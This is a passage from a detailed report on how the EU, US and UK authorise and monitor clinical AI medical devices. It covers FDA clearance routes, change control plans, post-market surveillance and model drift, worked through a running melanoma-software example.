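| Unannounced audits | At least every five years | Only for a specific reason |
| Fees | Set by each notified body | At least 50% lower for micro-enterprises and 25% lower for small ones |

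A company with fewer than ten employees that now faces a €120,000 fee would pay at most €60,000 and could defer payment until the assessment was complete. The European Commission would also accept a wider range of clinical data, including published studies of the device that have not been peer-reviewed.

The change to file review carries the most risk for AI. If a company sells 30 class IIa programs in the same category, the notified body would read one file at the start and the other 29 only if complaints or other data raised concerns. This may work for a device that breaks, because users notice and report the fault. But a model that misses cancers in one group of patients may produce few complaints, because neither the patients nor their doctors know at the time that it was wrong. Leaked test data would be equally hard to notice without reading the file. A better rule for software would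 require the notified body to read a random selection of the remaining files, which would give it a chance of finding such problems with modest extra work.

Ending fixed expiry dates is easier to defend. Renewal every five years is slow for software that changes every few months, and a review based on changes and performance data could come sooner. According to The Brussels Times, the Council also wants to end routine renewal, but would keep a single reassessment after five years for higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the Council's position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. This German association represents testing companies that earn fees from such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. But its objection has some force for class IIa and IIb software, where many files could go unread.

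## How the United States and the United Kingdom authorise clinical AI

In the United States, a single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether most moderate- and high-risk devices can be sold. In the EU, manufacturers can instead choose among dozens of competing assessors. Private reviewers examine some applications for the FDA, but they handled only about 3% of those for AI devices, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

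### The three routes to the US market

US law divides medical devices into three risk classes, from I (low) to III (high). All devices must meet general controls, such as registration, reporting of adverse events and a quality system. For class II, the FDA can add special controls, requirements for one type of device such as particular tests or warnings. The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

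| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | Share of 691 AI devices authorised by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is legally on the market | "Substantial equivalence": the same intended use, and no technical differences that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness | 96.7% |
| De Novo classification | The device is new, has no predicate and poses a low or moderate risk | General controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | 2.9% |
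| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, normally including clinical studies | 0.4% |

A new type of device starts in class III by law, even if it poses little risk, according to the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order on melanoma devices. Manufacturers therefore usually begin by searching the FDA's records for a predicate, a similar device that the agency has already cleared. A company whose software flags bleeding on brain scans, for example, can compare it with similar cleared programs. The company needs test results, often from stored scans, but usually doesn't need a trial showing that patients recover better.

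If there is no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency places the device in class I or II, and later products can use the device as a predicate. The first company therefore pays for evidence that gives its competitors a cheaper route to authorisation. Companies have a reason to word their product's intended use so that it matches that of an existing device.

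The FDA usually decides on a 510(k) within 90 days and aims to decide on a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025. Most EU notified bodies report 13 to 18 months for a new certificate, but that figure covers all kinds of devices and includes an audit of the quality system, which a 510(k) does not normally require.

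### The first autonomous diagnostic system

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It was the first AI system the agency authorised to make a diagnosis on its own. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes and, without a specialist reading the photographs first, the software advises either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

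The company tested the system in a prospective trial at ten primary care sites, with 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Graders at a separate reading centre made the reference diagnosis from more extensive images than the software received. Both results were available for 819 people:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software advised referral | 173 | 65 |
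| Software advised a later test | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%, above the company's preset goals of 85% and 82.5%. With 198 cases, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true value could be slightly below the goal. The software could not give a result for about 4% of the people who had a usable reference diagnosis.

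In the trial, 173 of 238 referrals (73%) were correct, but almost a quarter of the participants had the disease. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, only about half of the referrals would be correct. The trial did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight. Clinic staff took the photographs, so it did test the system under ordinary clinic conditions.

The authorisation of IDx-DR created a class II device type with special controls, including clinical performance data. A competing system, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate. Its maker still had to supply clinical results, so comparison with a predicate doesn't always spare a company a clinical study.

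### Decision support that US law leaves out

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative software, electronic patient records, programs that only store or display certain data, and lifestyle software unrelated to disease. Congress also excluded clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide on care, if it meets four criteria:

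- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostics, or patterns or signals from a device such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

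The first criterion keeps most current AI devices under regulation, because most analyse images. The third means that software for patients can't qualify for this exclusion. The fourth is difficult for a learned model to meet, because a doctor may be able to see which data went in but not how the model weighed them.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. FDA (2026) now writes that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It gives pairs of examples to show the limits of this policy:

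| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same software predicting an event within 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | The same software also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
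| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | The same software producing the findings from the image itself |

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change substantive but "a bit confusing", because the FDA still writes that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. Such software legally remains a device, but the FDA chooses not to act against it. The agency can withdraw this enforcement discretion without a new law. The FDA's position on emergencies is also unclear. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed "time-critical decision-making" as a reason for failing the criterion, yet the example of a heart problem within 24 hours leads to much the same result.

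In the EU, the antibiotic software would be in class IIa or higher, so its maker would need certification from a notified body. If the software uses AI, the maker would also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In the United States, the same software can reach doctors without the FDA seeing any evidence.

### Wellness products and a trial of later review

The FDA's general wellness policy covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle. Software that only encourages healthy habits is not legally a device. If its maker links those habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease, it depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

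The FDA expanded this policy in January 2026 to cover wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) gives some of the conditions: the product must not pierce the skin or be implanted, its outputs must be for wellness only, and it must not pose a safety risk or replace an authorised device. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure daily. The National Law Review reports that the agency objected to claims such as "medical grade". A similar feature might now avoid review if its maker described it more modestly.

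Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, manufacturers of some devices that treat or monitor chronic conditions can ask the FDA not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data on the device in use. The FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and chose the glucose-monitor company Dexcom first. The pilot could produce evidence that laboratory tests cannot, but patients use the devices before the FDA has finished assessing them.

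### What is on the FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The update of 4 September 2026 contains 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. IntuitionLabs counts 42 decisions in the two decades to 2015, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025.

Most of these devices analyse medical images. The table compares the 691 devices in a study of the list up to 2023 with a separate count of 295 clearances in 2025.

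| Specialty | Devices authorised by 2023 | Devices cleared in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 531 (77%) | 211 (72%) |
| Cardiovascular | 70 (10%) | 26 (9%) |
| Neurology | 20 (3%) | 14 (5%) |
| Other | 70 (10%) | 44 (15%) |

In the first half of 2026, radiology accounted for 135 of the 181 new entries (75%). The split by authorisation route has also hardly changed. In mid-2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices on the list, of which 1,195 (96%) had 510(k) clearance.

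The list has more entries than distinct products because many authorisations cover new versions of existing devices. A paper in *npj Digital Medicine* grouped 1,016 authorisations into 736 devices. The list also misses some AI. The FDA explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that it finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so a device may not appear if its manufacturer leaves those terms out.

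### Clinical testing and recalls

A study in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2025 examined the public record of all 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. The researchers read the FDA's summaries for the evidence before clearance, and checked reports of adverse events and recalls afterwards. IntuitionLabs gives these results:

| Finding | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary did not report the study design | 323 | 46.7% |
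| Summary did not report patients' demographics | 660 | 95.5% |
| Summary cited a randomised trial | 6 | 0.9% |
| Summary reported patients' health outcomes | 3 | 0.4% |
| Device had an associated peer-reviewed publication | 272 | 39.4% |
| Device had a reported adverse event | 36 | 5.2% |
| Manufacturer recalled the device | 40 | 5.8% |

Six devices had a randomised trial. They make up 1.6% of the 368 devices whose summaries reported a study design, not 1.6% of the whole sample, as IntuitionLabs states. Among devices with a reported method of data collection, 82.6% relied on retrospective data and 16.1% on prospective data.

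These figures describe only what the public can see. The FDA may have seen much more, since it notes that its summaries leave out most of the information in an application. The missing demographics are still a serious problem for hospitals. A clinic that treats many patients with dark skin cannot tell from such a summary whether the company tested the software on people like them.

The 40 recalled devices had 113 recalls, mostly over software problems. A recall often means a correction, such as an update, and the product may stay in use. Neither the recall rate nor the count of adverse events, which included one death, measures diagnostic accuracy well, because users may never learn of a missed tumour.

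### Chains of predicates

Each device that the FDA clears through 510(k) can become the predicate for another. Critics argue that many small differences can add up to a large one that no reviewer has assessed. If each new device had a sensitivity two percentage points below its predicate's, and the FDA judged each gap too small to matter, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80% in five steps. The technology can also change. IntuitionLabs, citing researchers in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) originate from devices without AI.

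The Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, recommended in 2011 that Congress replace the 510(k) route. It argued that equivalence to an older device does not show that a new one is safe and effective, especially if nobody tested the older device thoroughly.

The FDA rejected that recommendation. In 2018 its leaders acknowledged that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. They wrote that this did not make the products unsafe, though they wanted companies to use newer predicates. The agency also says it reviews the safety and effectiveness of every device on its AI list, including whether the studies suit the intended use. A device whose technology raises different questions of safety cannot use the 510(k) route. In its order on melanoma devices, the FDA writes that algorithms that keep changing during use would very likely fail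 this test if the predicate's algorithm is fixed.

Special controls are the best part of this defence because they can require the same clinical tests of every product in a chain. For example, the makers of retinopathy software can't rely on IDx-DR's trial alone. But this protection depends on how detailed the controls are, and some device types have few controls.

### Devices built on language models

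The FDA has cleared one device that its maker describes as using a large language model to talk to patients. UpDoc, which received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, and the patient reports glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within the clinician's limits.

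The public record does not confirm all of this. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The company announced the clearance only in June 2026, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned at the time that the announcement might refer to a newer version. But Steptoe and IntuitionLabs both say the product is the one cleared in December. UpDoc was still missing from the FDA's list of AI devices in September. On 10 June, about two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service had written that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

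UpDoc also tests the argument about predicates. Its predicate, d-Nav, already calculated insulin doses for the same kind of patient. The FDA's summary lists no clinical studies, but the company supplied software tests and a study of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. That evidence is reasonable for the dosing algorithm, which stays within the clinician's plan, but the conversation adds a different risk. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the software records 150, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number. Innolitics likewise considers extracting facts from conversation the language model's riskiest task. It also notes that UpDoc's device type, which the FDA classifies under lung-function calculators, has no detailed list of special controls.

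Other devices now use larger AI models too. In January 2026, Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that checks abdominal CT scans for urgent problems using a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. For 11 newly cleared findings, Aidoc reported an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98%. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to a chatbot for patients from RecovryAI and to two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. That status gives a product priority in review but does not allow the company to sell it.

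No language model has a publicly documented FDA authorisation to diagnose patients or choose their treatment by itself. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices. The agency suggested a procedure loosely based on how doctors are trained, in which a model would first take standard tests and then show how well it performs in clinical use. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments. The FDA has yet to turn the paper into policy.

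### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has left the EU's device system but still accepts devices that carry the CE marking under the MDR or IVDR. This recognition is due to end on 30 June 2030, but the government has proposed making it indefinite. Northern Ireland continues to apply the EU regulations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises the market across the UK. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to study problems such as false statements by language models and the monitoring of performance after sale. Manufacturers, regulators and the health service take part, but participation does not authorise a product.

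In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise on new rules. Of the 761 self-selected respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants:

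- staged authorisation, in which new models first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation if they perform well;
- continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their use;
- a public source of safety information about each device, including incidents;
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The government has not yet given its formal response. Staged authorisation resembles the American TEMPO pilot, since both let patients use a product while evidence is still being collected. Staged authorisation could conflict with the recognition of CE marks. A company that can sell in Britain with an EU certificate has little reason to accept a supervised first stage, unless the UK applies that stage to CE-marked products as well.

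### The melanoma software in the United States

Neither version of the melanoma software qualifies for the exclusion for decision support, because the FDA counts photographs of skin as medical images if software analyses them for a medical purpose. The wellness policy doesn't apply either, since both versions assess a disease.

The dermatologists' version would have faced a much harder route before 2026. The FDA put two earlier aids for melanoma diagnosis through premarket approval: MelaFind, which photographs lesions in several wavelengths of light, in 2011, and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical properties, in 2017. An order that took effect on 24 April 2026 moved this type of device to class II, so new products can use the 510(k) route. The order covers software that gives additional information to physicians trained in skin cancer.

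The FDA made this change against the advice of most members of its outside advisory panel, who said at a meeting in July 2022 that they wanted more information about how such devices perform in ordinary use. The agency replied that MelaFind's application, published research and reports of problems provided enough evidence, but it did add special controls in response to the panel. Companies must test the device across ages, body sites and skin types, and state on the label which patients it may not work well for. They must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the evidence from before sale makes this unnecessary.

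The company would still have to show that analysing ordinary dermatoscope photographs does not raise different safety questions from those raised by MelaFind or Nevisense. If it couldn't, it would probably need a De Novo request. A retrained version could require another clearance, unless a predetermined change control plan covered the change.

The phone version falls outside the new type because its users are not physicians. The panel had also advised stricter accuracy thresholds for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Without another predicate, the company would have to convince the FDA that special controls can manage the risk of false reassurance, or else apply for premarket approval.

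| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' version | Class III, possibly IIb | Class II with 510(k) clearance, if the FDA accepts a predicate |
| Phone version | Class III, possibly IIb | De Novo request or premarket approval |
| Who decides | A notified body that the company chooses and pays | The FDA |
| Differences between skin types | A search for bias under the AI Act from August 2028, in addition to device law | For the dermatologists' version, special controls that already require tests across skin types |

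The dermatologists' version would have an easier route in the United States, while the phone version might not. The FDA separates the two by who uses the result, as COCIR proposes for the EU. This is reasonable, since a dermatologist can overrule a wrong estimate. But the 52% sensitivity for patients with dark skin does not become acceptable just because the device is in a lower class. The special controls should reveal the gap, and the FDA would then have to decide whether a warning on the label is enough.

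## Changing the model and monitoring it after certification

Retraining can change a model's answers even if its name, screens and intended purpose stay the same. The certified version of the melanoma software might give a lesion a 12% chance of melanoma, while the retrained version gives the same lesion 31%, which could lead a dermatologist to remove the lesion. The technical file describes tests of the old version, so someone has to decide whether that evidence still applies to the new one.

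### When a change needs approval

Under Annex VI of the MDR, software needs a new device identifier, the code that distinguishes it in EUDAMED, if a change affects its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. The annex gives modified algorithms as an example. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new version number. A retrained model therefore usually counts as a new device in the database but does not always need a new certificate.

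The rules on certificates depend on the risk class. In class III, the notified body must approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. It then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new conformity assessment. Most software in classes IIa and IIb has only a quality system certificate, and the manufacturer must inform the notified body of plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. The contract and the notified body's procedures set out the details.

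For the melanoma software, a manufacturer might sort changes like this:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the results screen | Record it |
| Fix a security flaw without touching the model | Test and record it |
| Retrain the model on new photographs | Approval in class III; in lower classes, it depends on the notified body's procedures |
| Support a new type of camera | The same, because image quality affects accuracy |
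| Detect a second kind of skin cancer | New intended purpose, so new evidence and a new assessment |

Official guidance does little to settle the cases in the middle rows. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidance on changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only devices with certificates from before the MDR. In the United States, a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

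### Locked, retrained and continuously learning models

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. In periodic retraining, the manufacturer collects new data, trains and tests a new version, and replaces the old one, so the model stays locked between releases. A continuously learning model updates itself during use, without a person approving each change. Two clinics could start with the same continuously learning software and, six months later, get different estimates for the same photograph, with neither clinic using the version that the notified body assessed.

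Models on the market are generally locked, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*, a paper on software for supervising model updates. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) partly attribute this to the rules in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. An update can require a new conformity assessment, and they write that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. They give no figures for this, and one of them works for the device maker Philips, but the rules do give manufacturers a reason to avoid updates. A locked model is easier to assess, though its performance can still drift.

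### What a predetermined change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance. Its legal basis in the United States is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. It recommends three parts:

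| Part | Content | Example for the melanoma software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic and the same for all users | Retrain twice a year on photographs from the cameras already supported |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, and the limits each version must meet | Test on lesions from hospitals that supplied no training data, with minimum sensitivity and specificity |
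| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | More melanomas found, but perhaps more unnecessary removals |

If a version misses one of its limits, the company should record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the company needs a new submission if a change is not in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria.

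The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. In its 2024 text, the FDA gives the example of software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions, with a plan that covers additional phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer could add two such phones after showing that the software performs equally well on them. It could not add a heat-sensing camera or release a version for patients, because the plan covers neither. The company behind the melanoma software therefore could not use a plan to turn the dermatologists' version into the phone version.

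The agency will also consider plans for automatic updates and for updates that differ between hospitals. A company could use such a plan to adapt its software to one clinic's patients, which device law otherwise discourages.

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise small losses could add up over several updates, as critics fear with chains of predicates. Afdideh and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated series of updates to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their system flagged a version for clinicians to review if its sensitivity fell below 66% or was more than 1.5 percentage points lower than the original's. It flagged one version with a sensitivity of 70.2% because the original had reached 72.3%.

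In a later round, the researchers deliberately corrupted the new training data. Sensitivity fell to 43%, but the area under the curve, a common summary measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was still 0.91, compared with 0.92 at the start. This version would have passed under a plan that set a limit only for the area under the curve.

### The melanoma update under two plans

Suppose an update raises the melanoma software's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and lowers its specificity from 85% to 80%. The table shows the effect if 10,000 people each check one lesion and 1% of them have melanoma.

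| | Old version | Updated version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 90 | 93 | 3 more |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 7 | 3 fewer |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 1,980 | 495 more |
| Alarms that are right | 5.7% | 4.5% | |

The limits in the company's plan determine whether it may release the update. Suppose it tested the new version on 400 melanomas and 2,000 harmless lesions. At 95% confidence, the true sensitivity is probably between 90.5% and 95.5%, and the true specificity between 78.2% and 81.8%. Both plans below require the lower end of each range to meet the limit.

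| | Strict plan | Loose plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 90%: met | At least 90%: met |
| Specificity | At least 83%: not met | At least 78%: met |
| May the company release it? | No | Yes |

Under the strict plan, the company can keep selling the old version, retrain the model again, or seek separate approval for the update. If the test included only 100 melanomas, the range for sensitivity would be 88% to 98%, and the update would fail under both plans.

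The company might have got much the same figures just by lowering the old model's threshold. A plan that only required sensitivity to rise would be a poor safeguard, since software that flags every lesion has a sensitivity of 100%.

The limits should also depend on who uses the software. At 1% prevalence, the update causes 165 extra false alarms for each extra melanoma it finds. Among dermatologists' patients, where prevalence is 10%, it would find 30 more melanomas and cause 450 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra melanoma. A notified body could reasonably accept the update for dermatologists and reject it for the public.

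Neither plan protects patients with dark skin. If they account for 20 of the 400 melanomas in the test, the software could find 362 of the other 380 but only 10 of these 20 and still have an overall sensitivity of 93%. A separate sensitivity limit for this group would prevent that, but the company would need far more than 20 cases to test it.

### An update under a real plan

One company has used such a plan for Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version and its change plan in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

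| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 points or more, and the update passed easily. But the gain was three more patients correctly diagnosed and three fewer false alarms, which could be due to chance. The limit was also generous, because a 10-point drop from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the first version found. The team, which includes employees of the manufacturer, reused the patients from the study behind the first authorisation. This makes the comparison fair, but each reuse of a test set increases the risk that developers will adapt the model to it.

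Few authorised devices have such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. For 72% of these plans, all the elements the team looked for were publicly reported: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, the FDA would have authorised only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 together. That seems unlikely, since its final guidance came out just before 2025. The two teams probably searched or counted differently.

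### Change plans in the EU

The AI Act has a similar rule in Article 43(4), which requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Planned periodic retraining can also avoid a new assessment, because the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The rule will apply to devices from August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin.

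*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the MDR, so a manufacturer could plan a retraining that needs no new assessment under the AI Act but still needs the notified body's approval under the MDR.

The device revision proposal would reduce this mismatch. The European Commission wants notified bodies to distinguish three kinds of change: those a manufacturer can make without telling them first, those it must tell them about but can make without approval, and those that need approval. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. According to RAPS, the IMDRF has adopted a guideline on such plans. The British, American and Canadian regulators published joint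 principles for them in 2023.

MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports simpler rules on changes, but manufacturers may have to wait for them. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the amendment is in the MDR's requirements for notified bodies, which would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts. Different bodies might also agree to different limits. In the melanoma example, one could accept a specificity of 78% while another insisted on 83%, and a manufacturer could choose between them. Common guidance on limits would make this less likely.

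Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but object that these cover only changes a manufacturer can predict, which excludes open-ended learning. This restriction limits innovation, but it is a reasonable safeguard because an assessor can't set a test for a change that nobody has described. Their request for guidance on changes outside a plan is more persuasive, since manufacturers will continue to need such changes.

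### Surveillance and periodic reports

A change plan controls new versions, while post-market surveillance should show whether the current version still works. The MDR requires every manufacturer to write a surveillance plan and to use the results to update its risk file and clinical evaluation. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above must also write periodic safety update reports, which cover the main findings, the balance of benefits and risks, sales, and an estimate of how many people use the device. The European Commission has proposed requiring these reports less often.

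Complaints alone are not enough for monitoring AI after certification. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that a monitoring plan track changes in the input data, accuracy in each patient group, the number of alerts and how often doctors override them. The plan should also name the people responsible and set thresholds for action, such as returning to an earlier version. For the melanoma software, a sudden rise in rejected photographs could reveal a problem with a new camera months before the pathology results do.

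Monitoring accuracy takes many cases. Suppose the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. In a clinic that sees 20 melanomas a year, the software would be expected to find 16 instead of 18, but it would find 16 or fewer in about one year in eight by chance even if its sensitivity were still 90%. With 100 melanomas a year, it would find 80 or fewer by chance in only about one year in 500. Small clinics therefore can't detect such a decline alone, and the manufacturer has to combine their data.

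The company also needs to learn about missed cases. A dermatologist may remove a lesion despite a low estimate, and a pathologist may then find melanoma. People who get a low estimate from the phone version may never see a doctor, so the company will hear of fewer misses than actually occur.

### Reporting incidents

Under the MDR, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The reporting deadlines run from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident.

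| Serious incident | Current deadline | Device revision proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days | Unchanged |
| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | Unchanged |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 30 days |

The longer deadline would apply mainly to incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. It would give manufacturers more time to find the cause, and American manufacturers already have 30 days for most reports. But a software fault can affect every hospital that uses the software on the same day, so a near miss in one clinic may be a first warning for the others. Authorities could receive that warning two weeks later than under the current deadline.

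Under the MDR, a gradual loss of accuracy can count as an incident, but it is unclear whether a single missed melanoma does. The IVDR explicitly counts harm from a medical decision based on a device's result as an incident, and it requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results. This duty applies to software that reads slides of removed tissue, but the MDR has no equivalent wording for software that reads photographs of skin.

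Under Article 73 of the AI Act, manufacturers of medical devices will have to report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Harm to health will still be reported under device law. If the melanoma software repeatedly missed cancers in patients with dark skin, the manufacturer might have to report the fault under device law as a danger to health and under the AI Act as possible discrimination.

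### The hospital's part

The MDR requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to report suspected serious incidents, but it does not oblige hospitals to report them. Some countries, including Germany, require such reports under national law. American hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries usually to the manufacturer. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a hospital in the EU that identifies a serious incident with one of these systems will have to inform the provider immediately.

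*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* recommends that hospitals validate models locally and train staff, and warns that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically support a modified one. A dermatology clinic, for example, could store the version number with each estimate and compare the estimates with pathology results every few months. If accuracy fell after an update, the clinic could report the drop and the version number to the manufacturer.

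### Evidence of failure after deployment

A sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, is a well-known early example. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

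This test shows that a weak model can spread widely before anyone publishes an outside check. It doesn't prove drift, because it didn't show that the model had once worked better at that hospital. It is also weak evidence about certified devices, since the FDA had not reviewed the model. Drift did affect the same hospital in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the hospital switched the model off because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused spurious alerts.

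More recent work shows that drift is partly detectable. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether software could detect from the input data alone that a group of patients came from a different hospital. With groups of 500 or more, it detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. However, a move between hospitals is more abrupt than the gradual changes within one, and the method can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to disease.

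Correcting drift may be harder than detecting it. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a skin-cancer study from September 2026, found that the model's calibration drifted when the patient group changed. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 lesions given a 20% probability of cancer are cancer. A simple correction with one adjustable value was unreliable, which suggests that clinics should test a local adjustment before they rely on it.

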